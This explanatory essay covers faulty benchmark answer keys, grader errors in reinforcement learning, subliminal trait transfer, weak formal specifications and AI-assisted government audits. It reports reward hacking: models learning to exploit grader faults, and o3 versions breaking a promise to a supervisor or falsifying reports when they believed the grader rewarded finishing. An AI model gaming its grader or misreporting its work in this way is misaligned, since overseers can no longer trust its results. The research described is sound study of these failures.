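A benchmark is a standard test whose answer key consists of labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt and colleagues (2021) searched ten popular test sets for errors, using an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and people to check them. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set were wrong, but correcting or removing them did not change the models' rankings.

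Recent audits have found much higher rates, especially in tests of practical skills:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Share with faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | turning questions into database queries | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | turning questions into database queries | 62.8% |
| FrontierMath | very hard mathematics | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing real software | about 30% |

The first two figures come from *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026). The FrontierMath figure comes from *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) by Epoch AI, which runs the test. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The last figure is an estimate in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

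The audits use different definitions of a fault. In coding benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of tests that the model's program must pass, and these tests may reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The review found serious faults in 59.4 percent of those 138, including tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. The reviewers chose problems that OpenAI's model o3 often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but the faulty problems they found alone make up about 16 percent of all 500.

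*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates three causes of a lost point: a wrong answer from the model, a grader's failure to recognise a right answer, and a faulty question or answer key. After experts regraded the answers, the leading models scored close to the maximum on leading physics benchmarks.

A wrong key lowers the score of any model that answers correctly, but it does most damage when a weaker model makes the same mistake as the key. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong answers in its key:

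| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers to the 950 questions with a correct key | 930 | 910 |
| Right answers to the 50 questions with a wrong key | 50 | 20 |
| Answers that match the wrong key | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 93% |
| Reported accuracy | 93% | 94% |

Model A is five points better but appears one point worse. If none of B's mistakes had matched the key, B would have scored 91 percent and A would still have ranked first. A model's mistakes are likely to match errors in the key when the question contains a common trap or when a related model helped to write the key. Copying can also give a model an undeserved advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from the projects' own histories. A copied solution passes even a test so narrow that it rejects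 other programs that work just as well.

The reassuring result of 2021 no longer holds in general. Jin and Zhu corrected part of BIRD and found that the errors can seriously distort scores and rankings. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that rankings shift when auditors remove faulty tasks. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37 percent of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's full development set are faulty, or nearly 570. Correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by as much as two questions, since one may gain a correct answer while the other loses one. A lead of one percentage point is only about 15 questions, so the order of the top systems means little.

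Rerunning the code that produced an answer key doesn't necessarily reveal the key's errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines tests in which a model must apply written rules, such as an airline's baggage policy. It traces some wrong answers in the key to errors shared by the code that generates the key and the code that replays it, so the replay confirms the wrong answer. A better key would mark uncertain answers. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, into verified, revised and uncertain ones.

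### When a grade becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, developers train a model on grades instead of on correct answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be another language model, a set of tests for computer code, or a rule that compares the final answer with an answer key.

A common method called GRPO compares each score $r_i$ with the other scores for the same question:

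$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The optimiser makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose a model writes four answers and the grader gives one a 1 and the others a 0. The accepted answer has an $A_i$ of about +1.7, and each of the others has about −0.6. These values are the same even if the grader accepted a wrong answer and rejected a right one. Any explanation or doubt the grader expressed has no effect, because the formula uses only the scores.

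Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such graders. Some of the error rates they collected are:

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule that compares final answers, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, same mathematics test | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Model trained specifically to score mathematics | 39.2% | 2.0% |
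| Weak language model with a list of medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak language model with a list of science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

The last two rows use a panel of stronger models as ground truth, so the real rates may differ. Rules that match answers tend to reject too many correct answers, and language models tend to accept too many wrong ones, though the specialised mathematics model is an exception.

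Rule-based checkers often fail to match equivalent notations, such as "1/2" and "0.5". In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Tests for code can reject correct programs and accept wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified's tests reject many good programs, and for 28.5 percent of sampled tasks, a researcher's automated search found a program that passed despite being known to be wrong.

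If a grader's errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

When both error rates equal $\eta$, $J$ is the $1-2\eta$ of Angluin and Laird. The language model in the second row of the table has a $J$ of about 0.5, so training with its grades would get about half the signal that a perfect grader provides. In one experiment, researchers reversed the grades on 40 percent of questions, and a Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, while correct grades brought it to 75.9 percent. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 percent, although the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse.

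Experiments with Qwen models may make bad grades look more harmless than they are. Training with random grades raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct grades, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Random grades contain no information about which answers are correct, so the Qwen model must have improved for some other reason. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

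Experiments that train models on wrong labels may also include correct ones by mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked a dataset whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found correct ones among them. After they removed these, training on the wrong answers gave results 8 to 10 percent worse than training on clean data. Real human errors in database-query tasks lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percent.

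### Errors that a model learns to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added systematic errors to an otherwise perfect grader to test their effects. They used the grader to train two small models on sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly slowed learning. A fault that made the grader reject correct answers in a certain format also mostly slowed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

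Faults that made the grader accept wrong answers did more harm. When the grader accepted any answer close to the right one, nearly every answer got full marks after about 50 rounds of training, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", OLMo3-7B learned to begin its answers with that word and reached 64 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent under a perfect grader. When the word was "python", accuracy fell below 1 percent. The model had learned to write what looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result.

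A grader's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A fault that the model rarely triggers at first can come to dominate training, because each time the model triggers it by chance, it becomes more likely to do so again. Measuring a grader on a reference sample before training may miss such a fault, because the sample contains the model's current answers and training will change them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study outside reinforcement learning in which a grader's specificity fell from 68 to 17 percent as the models it graded became stronger.

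A model can exploit a fault only if it can find it, and many real faults never get this bad. In another study from the survey, poor tests for computer code raised the training score by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems hardly changed and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 rounds.

Repairs help with particular faults. One team used a small language model to recheck every answer that a rule rejected, which improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader in every tenth round was enough to turn plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required one in every second round. Even then, the model kept using the word that triggered the fault. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against all kinds of error.

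### Learning to please the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards, instead of finding the grader's faults one at a time by chance. This is hard to detect because the model behaves as its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos and articles in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not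 to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Later versions also sided with the grader more often on harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership and did not mention the grader, the results changed much less during training.

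This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more responsive to its grader, but on harmless style choices, the increase was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the invented documents favoured one side. o3 is now an old model, and its developers trained it further before release.

The result suggests that a grader's errors may matter even if the model never encounters them by chance. A model that has learned to predict what the grader will accept could infer that the grader checks only the final number, and then neglect the reasoning. Its high grades would accurately record what the grader accepted but would be poor evidence that the model did what the developers wanted.

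### Traits that pass through clean data

In principle, someone could find the errors described so far by comparing each label with the truth. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted list, then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than before training.

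No list contains a wrong entry, so checking the data row by row finds nothing. One proposed explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which digits it writes. A student with the same starting point would then imitate those digits best by moving towards the teacher's internal state, and so acquire the preference too. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the preference transferred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or already behaved very similarly.

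Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of the model itself. In their tests, the effect depended on the add-on's size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13 percent with no system prompt.

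Later work suggests that "artifact" is too strong. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) measured transfer in students with all their parameters trained. It used a different model and measured the probability of each animal's name, which is more sensitive than looking at the answers themselves, so both findings may be right. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher was instructed to hate the animal, so the numbers may pass on an association more readily than an opinion.

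The trait can also outlast several rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the original on numbers that model generated, and repeated this for ten generations. The students mentioned owls in 55.6 percent of answers in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because most of those models' output passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in other chains. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, so a test of its answers alone would have missed the trait, but its internal activity still leaned towards the teacher's.

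Scores can also pass a judge's traits to the model trained on them. In Kim and Choi's *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The student never read anything the judge wrote, but in 17 of 48 set-ups its preferences still moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animals' names by several percent, and they rarely showed in the student's answers. Kim and Choi also report that judges with a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive replies influenced students' answers, which would matter more in practice.

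They detected no transfer from judges of a different model family. An organisation that trains a small model on a large model's labels could therefore lower the risk by choosing models from different families, provided that it records which model wrote each label. Some risk would remain, because in a study that Vo and colleagues cite, ordinary text passed a trait between models of different designs.

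## Specifications and rules written by models

When a model writes a formal specification, it sets the standard that a program or proof must meet, so a mistake in the specification can make wrong work count as correct.

Usually, a model first turns a sentence into a statement in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A model or a person then writes a proof that a program satisfies the statement or, in mathematics, that the statement is true. Finally, a proof checker, a small program that accepts only valid logical steps, checks the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this work suits language models because a made-up step does no harm: the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

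That argument covers the proof but not the statement being proved. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a valid proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. The checker can't determine whether these describe the real program, or whether the theorem is what anyone wanted. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, but their point is a matter of logic.

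### A specification for sorting

Suppose a programmer asks a model to specify a function that sorts a list of numbers. The model writes that no number in the output $b_1, \dots, b_m$ may be smaller than the one before it:

$$b_i \le b_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i < m.$$

A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to compare. The proof would be very short, and the checker would correctly accept it.

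The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same elements as the input. But "the same elements" could mean the same values, or the same values equally often. The second reading requires

$$\text{count}(v, \text{input}) = \text{count}(v, \text{output}) \quad \text{for every number } v.$$

The difference matters when a number occurs twice, as in the list [3, 1, 3]:

| Function | Output | Sorted | Sorted, same values | Sorted, same values equally often |
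| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returns an empty list | [] | passes | fails | fails |
| Sorts and drops duplicates | [1, 3] | passes | passes | fails |
| Sorts | [1, 3, 3] | passes | passes | passes |

The last specification is the right one, though it still permits a function that takes a century to finish.

A specification can also be too strict. If the model had written $<$ instead of $\le$, no function could both sort [3, 1, 3] and keep both 3s. Every attempt at a proof would fail, and somebody would probably investigate. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so no failed proof prompts anyone to check it.

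An impossible assumption has the same effect as a weak goal. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test that includes deliberately wrong steps to see whether a model translates them faithfully. One step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51", where the correct value is 45. The model translated this into Lean but declared $x$ a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

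### Misstated problems in mathematics

Mathematicians have audited formal statements more thoroughly than most other users have. One common benchmark, miniF2F, contains 488 competition problems in both English and Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as written, and many others were too easy, for example because they left out part of the question, covered only non-negative numbers, or contained the answer that contestants had to find.

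One model then translated the English problems into Lean, and another proved the translations. Earlier reports had put the accuracy of these steps at about 97 and 71 percent, which suggested that about 69 percent of problems would get through both. When people compared the proved statements with the original problems, they found that only 34.8 percent of the problems had been both translated faithfully and proved. In the earlier reports, language models had graded the translations and had passed too many of them. The prover's 71 percent was also measured on the benchmark's own Lean statements, which were often much simpler than the English problems and easier to prove than faithful translations.

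The models in that study are now old, but newer collections still contain errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project led from Google DeepMind, has 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open problems. People wrote the early statements by hand, but most recent contributors use AI tools. The project has fixed 291 misstatements. In at least 83 percent of them, the original text was clear but the Lean version didn't match it.

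An audit of 100 statements from the collection, none of them open problems, found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven had small changes in meaning that left the problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could give a prover credit for a result it hadn't established. That is a low rate, but a user who sees only an accepted proof can't tell whether it proves one of those three.

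Sometimes the error is in the text being formalized. Erdős Problem 978 concerns whether certain polynomials take infinitely many values that are not divisible by any large power. Several attempts to write the problem in Lean showed that the English version lacked necessary conditions, and the maintainer of the Erdős problems website changed the text.

The Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 contained an extra assumption by mistake, which made the theorem weaker than intended. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the statement to an AI system called Aristotle, which found a proof. The proof never used the extra assumption, so it also established the intended theorem. The checker would have accepted a proof that relied on the assumption, even though that proof would not have established the intended theorem.

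### Who read the statements behind recent results

Several major results of 2026 have avoided this problem by using statements that already existed. *Formal Conjectures* lists three whose formal proofs were of statements already in the collection: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps, a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere, and OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI changed only technical details of the existing statement, such as notation and imports.

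The project requires a reviewer who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics to approve every contribution, and outside experts audited the first set of problems. People had therefore read the statements before anyone had a proof to defend. When a system proves or disproves an open problem, someone inspects the statement again. This seems to be the right policy, because when the maintainers examine the output of automatic provers, they mostly find misstatements.

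Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a still larger proof. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The final statement is that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. A program confirmed that this statement matches the version in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, so nobody has to read all 13 million lines to know what the proof establishes. Anthropic also shared the proof with Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the theorem.

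The comparison program is necessary because a model that writes both the statement and the proof can change the statement, even by accident. For example, it might redefine a symbol so that the statement reads the same but is easier to prove. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check each proof against them. This catches any later change to the statements, but not errors that were already in them.

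### Software and the 123 libraries

In software verification, a model may have to describe both the program and the goal, and it can mistranslate either one. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, implements Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement. Claude produced almost exactly the specification in the original Raft paper. This specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax and about 46 percent for agreement with the real code.

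A project by Anthropic and the company Theorem avoided that translation by working on the compiled programs themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it fails. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property. For any input under 64 megabytes, each of the 239 test programs exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer expects to hold at a certain point.)

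OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. The proof covers every input up to the size limit, while a fuzz test tries only some of them.

Software converted the fuzz tests into specifications. This is much safer than asking a model to invent a goal for each library, because developers had written the tests for their own purposes and the model could not weaken them. If the conversion is sound, reviewers also don't need to read hundreds of separate specifications, so they can concentrate on checking the conversion and the formal description of the processor and operating system. Anthropic is publishing some of the proofs and the parts that a reader has to trust, and it has invited outsiders to verify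 them.

The guarantee assumes one thread, a program with no libraries loaded at run time, a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor that works as described. It also covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use.

A program can be wrong without crashing. A date library that returned 1 January 1970 for every input would satisfy a no-crash specification, just as returning an empty list satisfies the weak specification for sorting. A developer could rule this out by asserting the correct date in the fuzz test, so some of the 239 proofs may establish more than others. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) addresses such errors, which break unwritten rules for how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect.

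A specification of what the program computes can exclude more errors. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard. Someone then has to check that the formal version of the standard is right.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) tested a different version of zlib, which came with a proof in Lean. Its main theorem states that compressing and then decompressing up to a gigabyte of data returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left everything unchanged.

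jmason (2026) quotes test results showing no memory errors in the application's own code over 105 million runs. But the tests also found two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One let an attacker make the program stop working, and nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proofs assumed to be correct.

### Benefit rules and company policies

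Governments and companies can also use models to turn written rules into code. Researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center have experimented with this approach, known as rules as code, for US public benefits. The source is usually a law or manual that people wrote for other people, and it may leave questions open.

Suppose a benefit is available to "residents who are employed or disabled, with a higher income limit from age 60". A model might write:

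`(resident and employed) or disabled`

The correct condition is `resident and (employed or disabled)`. The model's version gives the same result for every resident, so a test on local applicants would find no difference, but it also accepts disabled people who live elsewhere. If the model also writes `age > 60` instead of `age >= 60`, the code applies the wrong income limit to everyone who is exactly 60. A checker could still prove that the payment system follows both incorrect rules.

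A programmer can find these errors by comparing the code with the text. But if the text doesn't say whether a person with two homes counts as a resident, neither the programmer nor the model can settle the question. An official with the authority to interpret the rule has to decide. Tai and Li had the same difficulty with incompletely defined categories when they audited labelling instructions.

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks, which turn a company's policy document into logical rules and compare a chatbot's answers with them. When Amazon released the product in 2025, it advertised "up to 99%" accuracy in verifying answers and left customers to review and test the rules. An answer that agrees with a mistranslated rule could still pass, so the customer's review matters at least as much as the advertised accuracy.

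EU law will require digital passports for batteries. In *From Regulation to Implementation*, Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026) had five models write these passports in a standard industrial format. The 400 outputs contained nearly all the required information, and 63.2 percent of them fitted the schema. Only 13, or 3.2 percent, passed a full validator that also checks whether the parts of the document are consistent with one another.

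The passports fitted the schema less often when the models were given more instructions. With only the text of the regulation, 98 percent fitted, but with the full official template and extra explanation, only 5 percent did. Three of the five models were small. None of the five did well on the full validator, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed it 11.2 percent of the time.

Bücheler and colleagues also tested privacy assessments, for which EU law sets only general requirements. Given the legal text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced quite different sets of fields from run to run, scoring 0.51 out of 1 for consistency. A list of 21 required items raised the score to 0.77. Somebody had to interpret the law to write that list, so part of the improvement came from making the decision before the model did. As with replay, the output can be consistent even if the interpretation is wrong.

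### Ways to test a specification

The simplest way to check a specification or rule is to try it on cases with known answers, including some that must fail. A specification for sorting should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject both [1, 3] and the empty list. For a benefit rule, the most useful cases are those just below, at and just above each limit, and those that combine conditions, such as a disabled non-resident.

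*Formal Conjectures* uses this method on a large scale. It contains 2,144 small test statements, nearly all with proofs, which check that the definitions behave as expected. If a prover can disprove an easy case that mathematicians know to be true, a definition is probably wrong. The maintainers also use Google DeepMind's AlphaProof to try to prove and to disprove new submissions. These tests can't cover every case, and the audited set still contained 14 faults.

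In mutation testing, a tester deliberately breaks a correct program and checks whether it still meets the specification. The empty-list function and the one that drops duplicates are both mutants of a sorting function, and each reveals a different gap in the specification. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some of these specifications accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures.

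Another test, FaithformBench, puts errors into the original sentence instead of the program. A faithful translator should turn a false sentence into a false statement. All the specially trained translators it tested sometimes corrected the error silently, and those that did best on true sentences did this most. A company that tested a translator only on correct policies would therefore miss the problem, even though it needs an accurate translation when a policy contradicts itself.

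Translating a formal statement back into prose helps people who can't read formal languages. One model writes the English version, and a person or another model compares it with the original. Ospanov and colleagues found that automatic versions of this test can be far too lenient. When a translator called Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, the automatic judge passed 97.5 percent of the test problems, while people accepted 62.7 percent. For a better translator, Kimina, the figures were 98.4 and 90.6 percent.

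The number of attempts probably explains much of this. With only one attempt per problem, the judge was actually too strict with Kimina, passing 58.6 percent when people accepted 88.1 percent. But if a judge wrongly accepts just 1 percent of bad translations, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad ones is

$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 0.72.$$

Retrying until a judge approves therefore selects for the judge's mistakes, much as retrying a failed format check can.

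A more detailed comparison finds some errors that a general reading misses. *Fyan* (2026) describes an audit that grades the differences between a text and its formal version against a fixed list of harmless conversions. On 300 statements, it caught errors in scope and in words such as "all" and "some" that a judge reading the whole statement missed. It still missed 46 unfaithful statements, and in every one the model had detected a difference but classified it as harmless.

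Another approach is to have someone else formalize the same sentence independently and then try to prove the two versions equivalent. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark that compares specifications in this way. They judged 98.8 percent of Claude Code's specifications arguably valid, and 81.3 percent also passed the benchmark's own comparison. A failed comparison doesn't show which version is wrong, and if two models misread the sentence in the same way, their versions will match. The method works best when the second version comes from a person or predates the first, as with the Mathlib statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

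When a trusted program already exists, a tester can compare behaviour instead of text. As part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it met a formal specification. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and the standard one. The results matched 99.95 percent of the time, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases. Since the new interpreter provably follows the specification, their agreement is good evidence that the specification describes Python correctly, at least for the kinds of program in the test.

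### Reading the specification instead of the code

Defenders of formal verification reply that people have to read something either way, and a specification is usually much shorter than the code or the proof. Kleppmann expects the hard part to become writing the right specification, which still takes expertise, but considers this far easier than writing a proof by hand. The complete specification for sorting, for example, is two lines long, and it applies equally to a ten-line program and to a heavily optimized one that few people could follow.

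The argument is strongest when the statement uses only familiar ideas, as Fermat's Last Theorem does. Other short statements depend on long definitions. *Formal Conjectures* includes a one-line geometry conjecture about vector bundles, and checking it also requires knowing how Lean defines a vector bundle and what it means for one to split. The project has 251 files of definitions and supporting results that Mathlib lacks. An error in any of those definitions could change the meaning of a conjecture whose text looks right.

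Some specifications are also nearly as complicated as the programs they specify. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verification company Cryspen, describes an error in Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. A leading expert at Cryspen wrote the specification in August 2024, and from its first version it computed a different function from the standard. Nobody had noticed because the project's settings made the checker accept the link between the code and the specification without proof, while its status page listed that part as verified. Any attempt to complete the proof would have failed unless the code contained the same mistake.

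## AI-assisted audits of contracts, grants, accounts and AI systems

Audits often produce a list, such as contracts to cancel, payments to query or AI systems that misbehaved. When a model reads the material, each of its verdicts becomes a row that somebody acts on. The organisation usually intends a person to check the verdict first.

Two American cases from 2025 are unusually well documented because a source gave journalists the code in one and a court ordered the government to hand over its files in the other. Both involve the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025.

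### Contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to American veterans and has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. In February 2025, a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. On his second day on the job, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no background in health care or government, used AI to help write a program to review the VA's contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the program and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement.

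The program ran an older OpenAI model twice on each contract. On the first run, the model extracted the contract number, the total value and other details. On the second, it classified the contract as "munchable" (Lavingia's word for one that the VA could do without) or not. The prompt's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag contracts related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and work that the VA's own staff could do. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

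Many of the extracted values were wrong. The model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth \$34 million each, or more than \$37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as \$35,000. Each figure is plausible enough to pass a range check, but listing the most common values in the column would have revealed the problem. The extraction was also unnecessary, since public databases such as USASpending already held the correct figures.

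Even when a wrong value doesn't change the verdict on a contract, it inflates any estimate of the savings from cancelling that contract and could push a small contract to the top of a list sorted by size.

In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model also received very little of each contract. On both runs, the program passed on only the first 10,000 characters, which mostly contain summary information. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it, but the experts pointed out that OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much text.

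In one case, the model marked every field "not found" and still labeled the contract munchable. Its stated grounds were a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the contract was for administrative services. The contract actually paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The extraction step had correctly reported that it found nothing, but the program still required a verdict. A single line of code could have sent any contract with empty fields to a person instead.

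The prompt caused other bad verdicts. Its main test was closeness to patient care, and the model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices because it correctly judged them to be several steps removed from that care. Hospitals can't treat patients without many support services that fail this test, so a model that followed the prompt perfectly would still have produced a bad list. The prompt also didn't specify which contracts federal law requires, and the model flagged a core part of the VA's purchasing system.

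The program's developers made the prompt stricter over time. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to a mistake concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one such passage probably came from a session in which a colleague complained that the program was "not being aggressive enough". Correcting only the missed cases tends to raise a model's sensitivity and lower its specificity. A developer who looked only for missed savings would see the program improving even as it flagged more contracts that the VA needed.

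Lavingia says in his defence that other people were supposed to vet the list. He put the munchable contracts at the top and passed the list to VA employees. He says that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review" and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary also said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

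The numbers partly support this. By June 2025, the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, so at least 1,400 of the flagged ones were still in force. The reviewers had either rejected most of the list or not reached it yet. ProPublica matched at least two dozen flagged contracts to cancellations, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing device used in cancer research and another for analysing blood samples for a VA research project. But a match doesn't show that the flag caused the cancellation, since DOGE had been choosing VA contracts to cut before Lavingia arrived.

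The quality of the review is less clear. VA employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In the earlier round of cuts, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and were told in one internal email to keep the justification to 255 characters. Under those conditions, a reviewer could confirm that a contract was for ceiling lifts but would have little room to explain why hospitals need them.

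Outsiders have not been able to settle the matter by comparing the flagged contracts with the cancelled ones. ProPublica reports that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. They complained that the VA had never supplied a complete list of cancelled contracts and that the list it sent in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

### Humanities grants and an undefined category

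The other DOGE case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early 2025, NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant high, medium or low by how much it promoted DEI and other themes the new administration opposed, or "N/A" if it didn't. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review.

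The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), a federation of scholarly organisations, sued with other groups and several grant holders. ACLS's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Fox sent ChatGPT 1,162 descriptions of grants that staff had rated "N/A". He used the same prompt each time, asking whether the description related "at all to DEI" and telling ChatGPT to answer in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation.

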